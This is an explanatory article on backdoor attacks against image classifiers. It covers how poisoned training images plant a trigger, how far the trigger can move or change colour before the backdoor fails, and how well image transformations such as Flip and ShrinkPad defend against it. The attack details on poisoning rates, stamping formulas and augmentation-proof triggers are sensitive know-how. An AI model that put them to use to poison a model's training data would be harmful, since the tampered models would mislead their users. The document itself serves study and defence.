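# Static backdoor triggers in image classifiers: what happens when the trigger moves or changes appearance

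## What is a backdoor trigger, and what makes it static?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "deer" or "truck". Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from many labelled examples. A backdoor attack tampers with this training so that the model assigns a class chosen by the attacker, the target label, to any picture that contains a certain pattern, the trigger. The model behaves normally on other pictures. The trigger can be as simple as a small square in one corner.

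*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor trigger. Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay a cloud service to do it or download a model someone else has trained. Either way, they can't see what went into the training. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US traffic signs that mistook about 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when a yellow square about the size of a sticky note was on the sign.

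In most attacks over the next few years, the trigger had the same appearance and position in every image. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) studied this practice in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*.

### How a backdoor gets into the model

The attacker takes some ordinary training images, adds the trigger to each, and changes their labels to the target label. These are the poisoned images. The rest of the training set stays clean, and the model trains on both kinds in one pool. Li and colleagues write the goal of training as

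minimise over w: the average of L(C(x; w), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D_poisoned ∪ D_benign

Here w stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), C(x; w) is the model's answer for image x, and y is the label that came with the image. The loss L measures how far the answer is from the label. The expression has no term that distinguishes a poisoned image-label pair from a clean one.

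Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the attacker needs both clean images, which teach the model its real task, and poisoned images, which teach it the backdoor. A poisoned picture of a truck labeled "deer" contains nothing deer-like, so the model can fit that label most easily by using the square in the corner, which all the poisoned images share. Clean images have no square, so the model classifies them by the ordinary features of trucks and deer.

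A backdoor attack can work with few poisoned images. Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of all training images in their experiments on the trigger, but when Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, about 75 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 (0.15%) were enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed around 50 among some 600,000 photographs of faces. At that scale the attacker does not need to control the training, because one dishonest person on the team that collects the data could insert the images.

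Users don't notice the backdoor because they usually test a trained model on held-out images, which do not carry the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a model without a backdoor was right 99.5% of the time. The backdoored models' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and in some cases slightly lower. On images with the trigger, the same models gave the answer the attacker wanted at least 99.91% of the time.

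A user who can inspect the training data has a better chance of noticing the attack, since a truck labelled "deer" is obviously wrong. Turner and colleagues tried a crude version of this check. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training images by how implausible their labels were. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were clearly mislabelled.

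### Stamping the trigger onto an image

Li and colleagues describe the making of a poisoned image with one formula, which covers both opaque and faint triggers:

x_poisoned = (1 − α)x + α·trigger

The original image is x, and α is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that gives the trigger's opacity for each colour value of each pixel. The formula applies to each position separately. Where α is 0, the original image is unchanged, so for a small trigger α is 0 everywhere except on the patch.

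Brightness usually runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If a white trigger pixel is placed over an image pixel with a brightness of 90, then with α = 1 the result is 0 × 90 + 1 × 255 = 255, and the trigger replaces the pixel completely. With α = 0.2 the result is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 255 = 72 + 51 = 123, so the pixel becomes somewhat lighter but keeps most of its original content. The change also depends on the background, since a brighter pixel of 200 would go to 211, a difference few people would spot.

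### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly (some papers call it benign accuracy). The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. In symbols, with S for the stamping step,

ASR = Pr[ C(S(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

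An attacker wants both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy to be high. A model that labeled every picture "deer" would have a perfect ASR, but with ten equally common classes its clean accuracy would be 10%, and no user would accept it.

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. If the target label is "deer", a model that labels a stamped photograph of a deer "deer" is correct, which is no evidence of a backdoor. Including such images would inflate the ASR. With ten equally common classes, a fairly accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10%, and so would a backdoored model whose trigger had completely stopped working. Turner and colleagues use the same condition as Li and colleagues, but not everyone states it. The formula in a recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer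 Vision Domain*, averages over all test images, so low ASR figures from different papers are not always comparable.

A model with a low ASR can still misclassify stamped images. If it labels a stamped truck as a ship when the attacker's target is another class, the attack has failed, but the user still gets a wrong label.

### The three attacks

Li and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. They trained two common types of network, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, and used "deer" as the target label when comparing three attacks.

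BadNets is the simplest of them. The trigger is an opaque (α = 1) 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner. Poisoned images can come from any class and are labelled "deer". In the experiments that vary the trigger, the square consists of black (0) and grey (128) pixels.

Li and colleagues' Blended attack uses the same small square but makes it faint, with α = 0.2. In Chen and colleagues' attack of the same name, the pattern covers the entire photograph and is either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. Li and colleagues' "Blended" results are therefore evidence about a faint patch and may not carry over to a pattern that fills the image.

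Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack poisons only images that belong to the target class, so a person who checks the training set finds deer labelled as deer. Just stamping the trigger onto ordinary pictures of the target class hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one of the ten classes passed an ASR of 50%, even with a quarter of the class poisoned. The model can classify such pictures by their normal features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

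Turner and colleagues solved this by making the poisoned pictures hard to recognise. In the more effective of their two methods, they searched for the small change to each picture that most increased the error of an independently trained classifier, then added the trigger on top. They capped the total change at a level where the pictures still looked correctly labelled to them, which is roughly 5 brightness steps per colour value if the change is spread evenly over the image. The change spoils the normal features, so the trigger becomes the easiest thing to learn from. Using 75 such pictures gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. To check their explanation, they measured the model's loss on the poisoned pictures throughout training, and found that it was low with the trigger in place and stayed high without it.

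Turner and colleagues made the trigger in this attack symmetrical so that it would still work after data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping that many training programs use to get more variety from the same images. These changes can move a mark from one corner to another or cut it out of the image. The pattern is therefore repeated in all four corners, mirrored so that a left-right flip leaves it unchanged. In their test with "frog" as the target, augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless, while the four-corner trigger worked better than it had without augmentation.

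### Location, appearance and the static trigger

To study what happens when a trigger changes, one has to say what counts as the same trigger. Li and colleagues start from the minimum covering box, the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel where α is not 0. They then define two properties:

- The location of a trigger is the position of the bottom-right pixel of this box.
- The appearance of a trigger is the colour values and the arrangement of its pixels inside the box.

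Suppose we number the columns and rows of a CIFAR-10 image from 1 to 32, starting at the top left. A 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner fills columns 30 to 32 and rows 30 to 32, and its location is column 32, row 32. Sliding the square two pixels to the left changes its location to column 30, row 32, but leaves its appearance the same. Repainting its grey pixels from 128 to 100 changes only its appearance. The square's black pixels are part of the trigger too, because the box contains the trigger's opaque pixels, whatever their colour.

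The definition fits a compact patch best. If the trigger appears in all four corners or is a cartoon laid over the entire photograph, the smallest box that contains it is the whole image, so its location gives very little information.

A static trigger has the same location and appearance in the training images and the test images. Li and colleagues kept the trigger static in their experiments by randomly cropping the clean pictures before stamping it on them, so the BadNets square covered the same nine pixels of every poisoned image.

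Static triggers were the normal case, though Li and colleagues slightly overstated this when they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all existing attacks used them. In the traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues placed and scaled the trigger according to the position and size of the sign, so it varied from picture to picture. Chen and colleagues allowed the attacker to blend the pattern in faintly for training images, which a person might look at, and more strongly at test time. A month before Li and colleagues posted their paper, Salem and colleagues had published attacks that draw a new random pattern for each image and put it at a random place. The static trigger remains a standard category. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) sorts attacks into static and dynamic ones and gives BadNets as its example of a fixed patch.

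Other designs don't use a fixed pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) generates a different trigger for each image, and *WaNet* (2021) slightly warps the whole image, so there is no patch to move.

Li and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2020 and revised it until January 2021. A six-page version, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, followed in April 2021 for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It focuses more on cameras, since a photograph of a printed trigger rarely reproduces the exact position and colours used in training. In both versions, Li and colleagues ask whether a trigger still activates the backdoor when it differs from the one in the training images. They found that a small difference can make the attack fail, and they saw this as a way for users to defend themselves with little effort.

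## How far can a trigger move or change before the backdoor fails?

Li and colleagues measured how moving the trigger or changing its appearance affects BadNets. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 networks with the black-and-grey square in its usual corner, then changed the square only in the test images. They varied its position and the brightness of its grey pixels separately, in two experiments.

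### Moving the trigger

The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its training position, but fell below 50% when Li and colleagues moved it by two or three pixels. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* presents the same measurements, so it is not a replication.

A shift of two or three pixels is large for a CIFAR-10 image. Three pixels is about 9% of the image's width, and a 3×3 square that moves that far no longer covers any of its old pixels. In a 224-pixel-wide photograph, the same proportion would be 21 pixels, which a person would easily see.

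Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) also found that the trigger's location matters, using a different network and a larger trigger. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, they stamped an 8×8 square with a random pattern onto 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They tried the upper-left corner, the middle and the lower-right corner, and ran each experiment ten times. The ASR was at least 90% only when the test position matched the training position. In other positions it reached 33% at most, and poisoning many more images hardly helped. The smallest move they tested was 12 pixels both across and down, so their results don't show whether a shift of two or three pixels is enough to stop an attack.

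### Changing the trigger's colours

In the colour experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the grey value of 128 with other values from 0 to 255. The ASR fell sharply with darker values but did not change with lighter ones. At 0 the square is plain black with no pattern, and at 255 it has twice its original contrast. The backdoor plausibly depends on a minimum contrast between the square's light and dark pixels, but an experiment that varies only the grey value can't establish this.

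Li and colleagues concluded that the attack is sensitive to the trigger's appearance, but the tests in their appendix give this little support. There they used ResNet-34, made the square black and white, and altered the colours of the whole test image. One test added random noise to every pixel:

| Noise (standard deviation, in brightness steps) | Clean accuracy, BadNets model | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | ASR, label-consistent |
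|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 15 | 58.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Under the strongest noise, the BadNets model classified only 36.4% of images without the trigger correctly, yet the trigger still worked every time. At that accuracy, the model must still have classified at least 29% of the images from classes other than "deer" correctly, and adding the trigger changed all of those predictions to "deer". A tendency to label noisy images "deer" therefore can't fully explain the trigger's success.

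Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also did little to stop the attacks. BadNets' success rate stayed at 100%. The label-consistent attack had the largest drop, from 98.7% to 92.6%, under the strongest brightness change.

However, these tests change the trigger less than they appear to. Changing an image's hue or saturation does not alter black and white pixels. The strongest brightness setting multiplies pixel values by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, so a white pixel never falls below 153 and a black one stays at 0. Noise of 20 brightness steps is also small compared with a contrast of 255. Li and colleagues also suspected that the trigger had barely changed. The appendix is therefore compatible with the grey-pixel result, but it shows that a high-contrast trigger can still work after quite strong colour changes.

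Other patterns are more fragile. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) tested small pictures as triggers on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the trigger alone. Noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels barely changed the ASR of a butterfly (98.0% to 97.8%) but reduced that of a rainbow from 96.4% to 62.4%. Cropping the butterfly to the central 36% of its area reduced its ASR to 26.3%.

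The evidence on appearance is much weaker than the evidence on location. Li and colleagues' evidence on appearance comes from one colour in one trigger, and only darkening had an effect. Later colour tests found almost no effect, and the results for other triggers depend heavily on the pattern. For location, Li and colleagues' results on two networks agree with each other and with Koffas and colleagues' independent test. Li and colleagues say the exact effect of appearance is still unclear and advise users who want to disable a trigger to flip or shrink the image rather than recolour it.

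### Why location could matter

The simplest explanation is that the training images always had the trigger in the same place. Li and colleagues stamped the square after cropping, so a model could rely on its exact position without doing worse in training.

Many training programs would instead crop images that already carry the trigger, because an attacker who only supplies data has to stamp them before training. If the program adds a four-pixel border to each image and cuts out a random 32×32 window, as Li and colleagues' did, there are 81 equally likely crops. Only one leaves the square where it was. The whole square remains in 25 of them, part of it in 24, and none of it in the other 32. A random left-right flip would also move the square to the left side half of the time.

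Li and colleagues did not report the location test with this order. A BadNets model with a quarter of its images poisoned would probably still learn the backdoor and would tolerate small shifts better, because it would train on thousands of examples with the square in slightly different places. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors* supports this indirectly. Its attackers varied the trigger's position in only 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and the trigger then worked at random positions in test images, with an ASR between 96.4% and 99.3% across five attacks. The networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, were similar to those Li and colleagues used. Since networks of this type can learn a trigger that works almost anywhere, the sensitivity to location probably comes mainly from keeping the trigger in a fixed position during training.

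For a weaker attack, cropping and flipping images after stamping can stop the backdoor from forming. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the label-consistent attack with 500 poisoned images and a 3×3 patch in the lower-right corner. The attack succeeded in 86% of 100 trials, but in only 1% when training also included random flips and crops and normalisation (a standard rescaling of the colour values). This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that augmentation made a one-corner trigger useless.

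Displacement of the patch can't be the only reason, because Schwarzschild and colleagues also saw the success rate fall, from 69% to 11%, for an attack whose poisoned images contain no visible patch for cropping to displace. Augmentation seems to make models harder to poison in general, perhaps because they memorise less of their training data. Koffas and colleagues likewise found that backdoors were easier to implant in models that could overfit, or fit their training examples too closely. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't move the trigger at test time in any of their experiments, so their results show how much an attack depends on the training set-up, but not how far a BadNets trigger could move after ordinary augmentation.

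#### Can the network's design explain it?

Both networks are convolutional, so they slide the same small filters across the image. A filter that responds to the square in one corner should therefore respond to it elsewhere too. Some networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each filter's map of responses with its average and so discards where the response occurred. Koffas and colleagues suspected that this step would make a trigger work in any position, even if the attacker had used only one position in training.

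In sound recognition, pooling made the attack work at new positions, as expected, at least in the larger network. The trigger was a short 7 kHz tone at the beginning, middle or end of a recording. Without pooling, the attack succeeded only when the tone came at the same point as in training, but with pooling it succeeded at all three. In a smaller network, however, pooling weakened the attack even at the original position, and with 30 classes of sound the attack stopped working entirely. In one text classifier, pooling made the trigger phrase about equally effective everywhere, but the attack success rate never passed 65%.

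Pooling did not work for images, where Koffas and colleagues reached 33% on CIFAR-10 with it. They suggest that deep image networks have already discarded spatial information in their earlier layers, but this is hard to follow, since losing that information should make the trigger's position matter less. ResNet-34 also challenges any explanation based on pooling, because its standard design ends in global average pooling and Li and colleagues still found it sensitive to a shift of a few pixels.

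Information about position must therefore enter before the final average. One likely source is the edge of the image. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros so that filters can be applied at the border, so a filter at the edge receives different input from one in the middle. Li and colleagues' square touches two edges, and moving it just one pixel up and to the left separates it from both. A model could learn to respond to the combination of square and border. None of these papers tests this inference, but one could check it by training with the square a few pixels in from the corner and repeating the location test.

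Some independent evidence suggests that image networks use absolute position. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, found that an attack's success depended on the trigger's position, though no position was best for every dataset and model. The paper concluded that convolutional networks sometimes use a trigger's absolute location to learn it more easily.

### Inside the model when the trigger fails

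Li and colleagues also examined how a backdoored model processes a triggered image after a transformation that stops the trigger from working. They shrank each image by four pixels and padded it back to full size, which moved the trigger and made it slightly smaller.

They first drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the score for a class would respond to a small change in each pixel. For an ordinary triggered image, the important pixels were mostly in the trigger, but after the transformation they were mostly along the object's outline.

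Their other method compares the parts of the network that matter for each image. It attaches an adjustable gate to every channel (the output of one filter) in every layer, and searches for gate values that solve

minimise over Λ: L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ · Σ|λᵢ|, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here f(x) is the model's normal output, f(x; Λ) is its output with the gates in place, and λᵢ holds the gate values for layer i. The first term keeps the output the same, and the second pushes as many gates as possible towards zero. The gates that stay open mark the "critical data routing path", the channels that contribute most to the output.

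Li and colleagues computed these paths for 100 clean images, the same images with the trigger, and the triggered images after shrinking and padding. Under standard BadNets, the model processed the transformed triggered images much like clean ones. Their paths correlated strongly with those of the clean images and much less with those of the untransformed triggered images.

This is a useful description, but it does not explain why the trigger failed. The saliency maps are for the class the model predicted, and the gates have to reproduce the model's output. So once a triggered truck is labeled "truck" again, its map and path should resemble those of a clean truck, whatever stopped the trigger.

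### Triggers on faces

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) studied the same question independently of Li and colleagues. They used a backdoored face-recognition network that another team had released. The network distinguishes 2,622 people, and its trigger is a semi-transparent coloured square in a fixed position. The attackers had computed the trigger's pattern to suit the network.

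Pasquini and Böhme transformed the trigger before adding it to the photograph, so the face did not change. They rotated, resized, sheared and shifted the trigger, covered parts of it, and altered its colours, contrast, brightness, sharpness and opacity. The original trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%. The network recognised only 10% of faces correctly with that trigger present, compared with about 75% on clean photographs.

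For most transformations, the attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily as the change grew. Misplacing or partly covering the trigger lowered the ASR most. Shrinking the trigger lowered it much more than enlarging it did, and covering the trigger's inner or upper-left part lowered it more than covering the same area elsewhere. Sharpening or blurring the trigger had almost no effect. More contrast or opacity raised the ASR, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that lighter grey pixels did not weaken the attack.

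Location had a less simple effect than on CIFAR-10. Shifting the trigger towards the centre of the photograph raised the ASR, with small peaks whenever the shift was a multiple of eight pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suggest a link to JPEG compression, which divides images into 8×8 blocks, though leaving out the last compression step changed the ASR by less than two percentage points. The peaks may also arise because image networks usually halve the resolution several times. After three halvings, a shift by a multiple of eight pixels is a whole number of steps on the coarser grid.

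For each transformation, they then looked for the smallest change that brought the ASR below 50%. Every such change they found was visible, so they called the attack "somewhat robust". This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' results than it seems to, because a three-pixel shift in a 32-pixel image is also visible.

The 50% line also needs care because the backdoored network sometimes predicted the target person when there was no trigger. It did so for 32% of the clean photographs in which the face was too small to overlap the trigger's usual position. The original network was already poor at recognising those faces, and the backdoor changed many of its wrong answers to the target label. On a network that estimates age, the ASR started below 85% and never dropped under 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. Moving the trigger towards the centre did not help the attack on that network,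 so the benefit of doing so may be specific to the face network.

Pasquini and Böhme also printed the trigger and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. A red frame on the screen showed where to hold it, and the program took a picture when the trigger matched the frame. The ASR was similar to that of a digital trigger with the same rotation, size or shift, although the network was usually less confident. The changes that make a digital trigger fail therefore seem to predict fairly well which changes make a printed one fail, at least when the holder can see where to place it.

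### Can a different pattern activate the backdoor?

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for patterns that look nothing like the original trigger but have the same effect.

Their method uses the model's features, the 512 numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final layer. They averaged these over clean images and over triggered images, and took the difference as the "backdoor direction" d. Then, for each new image, they looked for small pixel changes that maximise

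J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_target) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term, CE, is the loss for the target label and favours changes that produce that label. The second, weighted by β, favours changes that move the image's features, φ(x), in the same direction as the original trigger does. With changes of up to 32 brightness steps per colour value, this worked on 99.78% of images for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, compared with an ASR of 97.30% for the original white square.

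The new patterns also still worked after attempts to repair the model. The repair method BAN reduced the original trigger's ASR to 11.73%, about chance level for ten classes, but a new search on the repaired model still succeeded on 80.88% of images.

It is less clear that these patterns use the backdoor. Someone with full access to a clean network can usually make small pixel changes that produce any label they like (adversarial examples). Abad and colleagues found that a standard search for these, without the backdoor direction, succeeded on 98.18% of images with changes of only 8 brightness steps. The direction d may also partly reflect ordinary features of the target class, because it points towards whatever makes the model predict that label. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do nothing to clean models, but they report no such check for the optimised patterns, so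 one can't tell how much of the success is due to the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues' result does not conflict with Li and colleagues'. Abad and colleagues used the model's internal values to compute a separate pattern for every image, whereas Li and colleagues moved a fixed square without any search. A backdoor could respond to many carefully chosen patterns and still fail when its own trigger moves three pixels. If so, a user could not conclude that the backdoor is gone just because a trigger has stopped working.

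## Can a user disable a backdoor by transforming the image?

A BadNets trigger can fail after moving only two or three pixels, so Li and colleagues proposed moving it on purpose. The user applies a transformation T to every image x and has the model classify T(x). The backdoor stays in the model, but a trigger whose position or size has changed may no longer activate it.

Transforming the image doesn't require the user to retrain the model, collect clean images or know what the trigger looks like. The defence can also be used with a model that runs on someone else's server and returns only labels. However, a user who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much a transformation lowers clean accuracy, but can't test whether it stops the attack.

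### How Flip and ShrinkPad work

Li and colleagues tested two spatial transformations because noise and colour changes had barely weakened the attacks. Flip mirrors the image left to right, which moves a square trigger from the bottom-right corner to the bottom-left. Mirroring is fine for photographs of animals and vehicles, but it makes a "keep left" sign look like a "keep right" sign.

ShrinkPad-n shrinks the image by n pixels in each direction, then pads it back to full size with black at a random offset. On a 32×32 image, ShrinkPad-4 has two steps:

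1. The image shrinks to 28×28, so a 3×3 trigger becomes 3 × 28/32 = 2.625 pixels wide. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest old ones (bilinear interpolation). This blends the trigger's edge into the background and turns neighbouring black and white pixels partly grey.
2. The small image goes into a black 32×32 frame. Four spare columns allow five horizontal offsets and four spare rows allow five vertical ones, which makes 25 placements.

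*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a toolbox of attack and defence code, uses the same image size and padding in its ShrinkPad example.

Only one of the 25 placements puts the trigger back in its original corner. If all placements are equally likely, a trigger that always worked there would have an ASR of at least 4%. Li and colleagues measured 1.5% on ResNet-34, so the trigger probably failed most of the time even in that corner, presumably because shrinking had changed it too much. ShrinkPad-2 has only nine placements and alters the trigger less. Its ASR was 14.9%, not far above the 11% expected if the trigger always worked in its original corner and nowhere else. On VGG-19 the ASR was 22.7%, so shrinking by two pixels is not a reliable defense.

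### The original results

Li and colleagues compared their two transformations with three existing defences. An auto-encoder compresses and rebuilds each image, which tends to lose small details such as a trigger. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Neural Cleanse estimates the trigger from the model, then uses that estimate to repair the model.

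The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The last attack is BadNets triggered by a universal perturbation, a noise pattern computed on a clean model to cause errors on most images.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | Universal perturbation | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% / 100% | 93.1% / 100% | 93.1% / 98.7% | 93.9% / 100% | none |
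| Flip | 93.6% / 0.8% | 92.8% / 0.8% | 92.3% / 98.8% | 93.6% / 0.7% | about 0 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 91.4% / 1.5% | 90.6% / 1.8% | 89.9% / 4.8% | 91.5% / 6.2% | about 0 |
| Auto-encoder | 87.5% / 2.7% | 87.2% / 1.9% | 88.4% / 2.1% | 85.9% / 4.5% | about 33 minutes |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.1% / 0% | 91.9% / 0.3% | 92.0% / 18.9% | 87.8% / 1.6% | about 10 minutes |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.4% / 0.7% | 91.4% / 0.5% | 91.2% / 1.4% | 73.3% / 100% | about 22 hours |

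Flip reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.8%, which is about as low as any defence could get it. A model with 93.6% clean accuracy mislabels 6.4% of images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label about 0.7% of images from other classes "deer" even without a trigger.

Flip had no effect on the label-consistent attack, whose four-corner trigger looks the same when mirrored. ShrinkPad-4 stopped that attack too, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three points on ResNet-34 and about four on VGG-19. A user who doesn't know whether the trigger is symmetrical would have to accept that loss.

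Li and colleagues concluded that their defence was on par with Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, which need clean images and access to the model's weights. The table mostly supports this, and their defence is much faster. They also wrote that the other two defences fail against the universal perturbation. This is true of Neural Cleanse, but Fine-Pruning failed only on VGG-19, where it cut clean accuracy to 46.9%. On ResNet-34, Fine-Pruning left a lower ASR than ShrinkPad-4 did but reduced clean accuracy by almost four points more.

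### Later tests

Three later papers tested ShrinkPad against more attacks. Each proposes a competing defence and uses ShrinkPad as a baseline, so the researchers had little reason to look for its best settings. One of the three, *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), shares an author, Yiming Li, with the original paper. It used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Without a defence, all the attacks below had an ASR above 95% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on the ImageNet classes. The table shows how ShrinkPad affected them.

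| Attack | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR left, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet classes | ASR left, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.24% → 84.51% | 13.37% | 65.42% → 61.44% | 2.65% |
| Blended | 91.04% → 83.95% | 5.94% | 66.15% → 59.84% | 24.53% |
| Label-consistent | 92.12% → 85.87% | 9.61% | 67.44% → 61.48% | 0.86% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.34% → 84.42% | 9.34% | 66.76% → 62.44% | 6.37% |
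| WaNet | 91.15% → 84.45% | 34.79% | 67.11% → 59.44% | 40.12% |
| BATT | 92.48% → 86.13% | 100% | 67.76% → 70.40% | 100% |

ShrinkPad still greatly weakened most of the attacks. Blended here uses the Hello Kitty picture, so these figures also extend the evidence beyond Li and colleagues' faint patch. WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding a patch, kept over a third of its success. BATT was unaffected, for reasons explained below.

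On CIFAR-10, the results for BadNets are clearly worse than the original ones. The ASR was 13.37% instead of 1.5%, and clean accuracy fell by almost seven points instead of three. A weaker setting of ShrinkPad would explain the higher ASR but not the greater loss of accuracy. Differences in training may matter more. Li and colleagues cropped their training images at random, so their networks had already learned from off-centre pictures with blank edges. A network without such training would probably perform less well with ShrinkPad, and a user who downloads a finished model can't control how it was trained.

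More elaborate ways of cleaning an image were not reliably better. BDMAE hides parts of an image and uses a generative model to fill them in. On CIFAR-10, it left BadNets with an ASR of 3.18% but Blended with an ASR of 84.80%.

### Does a stronger transformation have to cost accuracy?

Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that defences of this kind face a trade-off. The user doesn't know which features of an image belong to the trigger, so the transformation has to change all of them, including those the model needs to recognise the object. When the researchers increased ShrinkPad's padding on a BadNets model, the ASR and clean accuracy both fell, and the features of clean images moved further from their original positions.

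They support the argument with a theorem:

average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

F(x) is the model's list of predicted probabilities for an image x, x̃ is the transformed image, and K is the number of classes. The symbols μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the model's features over all original and all transformed images. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the features would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The factor α increases as the transformed image depends more closely on the original.

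Chen, Shao and colleagues apply this to triggered images. If a transformation barely changes their features, the predictions can't change much either, so the backdoor survives. A transformation that changes the features more can disable the backdoor, but it may also worsen predictions on clean images.

However, the inequality is false as stated. Suppose half the images show trucks and half show ships, and the transformation replaces each truck with a random ship and each ship with a random truck. The overall distribution of features does not change, so W₁ is zero. With α equal to 2, the right-hand side is also zero, yet every prediction has changed.

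Even a corrected theorem would only limit how much a transformation can change the predictions. It wouldn't show that disabling a trigger must harm clean images. Flip cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point, because mirroring an image moves the trigger to the wrong corner but still leaves a truck looking like an ordinary truck. The trade-off measured for ShrinkPad therefore need not hold for every transformation.

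Their defence, REFINE, is meant to avoid the trade-off by changing what the model's labels mean. It shuffles the classes, trains a network to alter images so that the model gives the shuffled labels, and translates the labels back. The ASR was below 3% for every attack in the table, but REFINE needs unlabelled images and about 37 minutes of training.

### A low attack success rate is not a correct answer

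Poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class. Li and colleagues did not report it, and it can't be worked out from the ASR. Their trigger covered less than 1% of the image and clean accuracy stayed around 90%, so the transformations probably restored the true label for most of their triggered images, but this can't be assumed for other attacks.

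*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) reports all three measures for ShrinkPad. One of the attacks it tests, SIG, lays faint stripes over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad reduced SIG's ASR from 99.9% to 0.1%, but poisoned accuracy was only 36.1%, so most triggered images got a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen. ShrinkPad itself caused some of these errors, since it also lowered clean accuracy to 74.2%. The stripes probably caused many of the others, because shrinking an image doesn't remove them.

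Their results on German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset) are more extreme. On average over ten attacks, ShrinkPad reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 8.2% and left an ASR of 17.3% and a poisoned accuracy of 5.6%. The attacks mostly failed because the model could hardly recognise any signs. A user who checked clean accuracy would notice this and choose a milder setting or another defence.

On traffic signs, ShrinkPad's results vary widely with the attack. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) measured poisoned accuracy under ShrinkPad for seven attacks on three combinations of dataset and network. The lowest figure was 4.14% for Blended, and the highest was 91.73% for FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Both came from the same type of network on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. For BadNets, poisoned accuracy was 67.43% and 64.20% on the two CIFAR-10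 networks but 27.06% on GTSRB.

In their comparison, Ahlers and colleagues report neither the ASR nor the clean accuracy under ShrinkPad, so the 4.14% could mean either that the backdoor survived or that the model gave other wrong answers. A poisoned accuracy of 91.73% is easier to interpret, because the model can reach it only if the trigger fails and the model can still classify the signs correctly.

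The competing defence, FIRE, estimates how the trigger shifts the model's internal features and subtracts that shift. It relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious images and improves as more of them arrive. ShrinkPad had higher poisoned accuracy on the first flagged image in 17 of the 21 settings, but by the tenth image FIRE was ahead in 19. ShrinkPad took 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 to 26 for FIRE.

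### Which transformation works best?

Miah and Bi compared ten transformations on CIFAR-10, using five attacks and 100 random images with and without the trigger. When a transformation had a natural inverse, they applied that afterwards, so that the object ended up roughly where it started. For example, they rotated images by 15 degrees and back, or blurred and then sharpened them. The other transformations included JPEG compression, added noise, cropping, and changes of perspective and colour.

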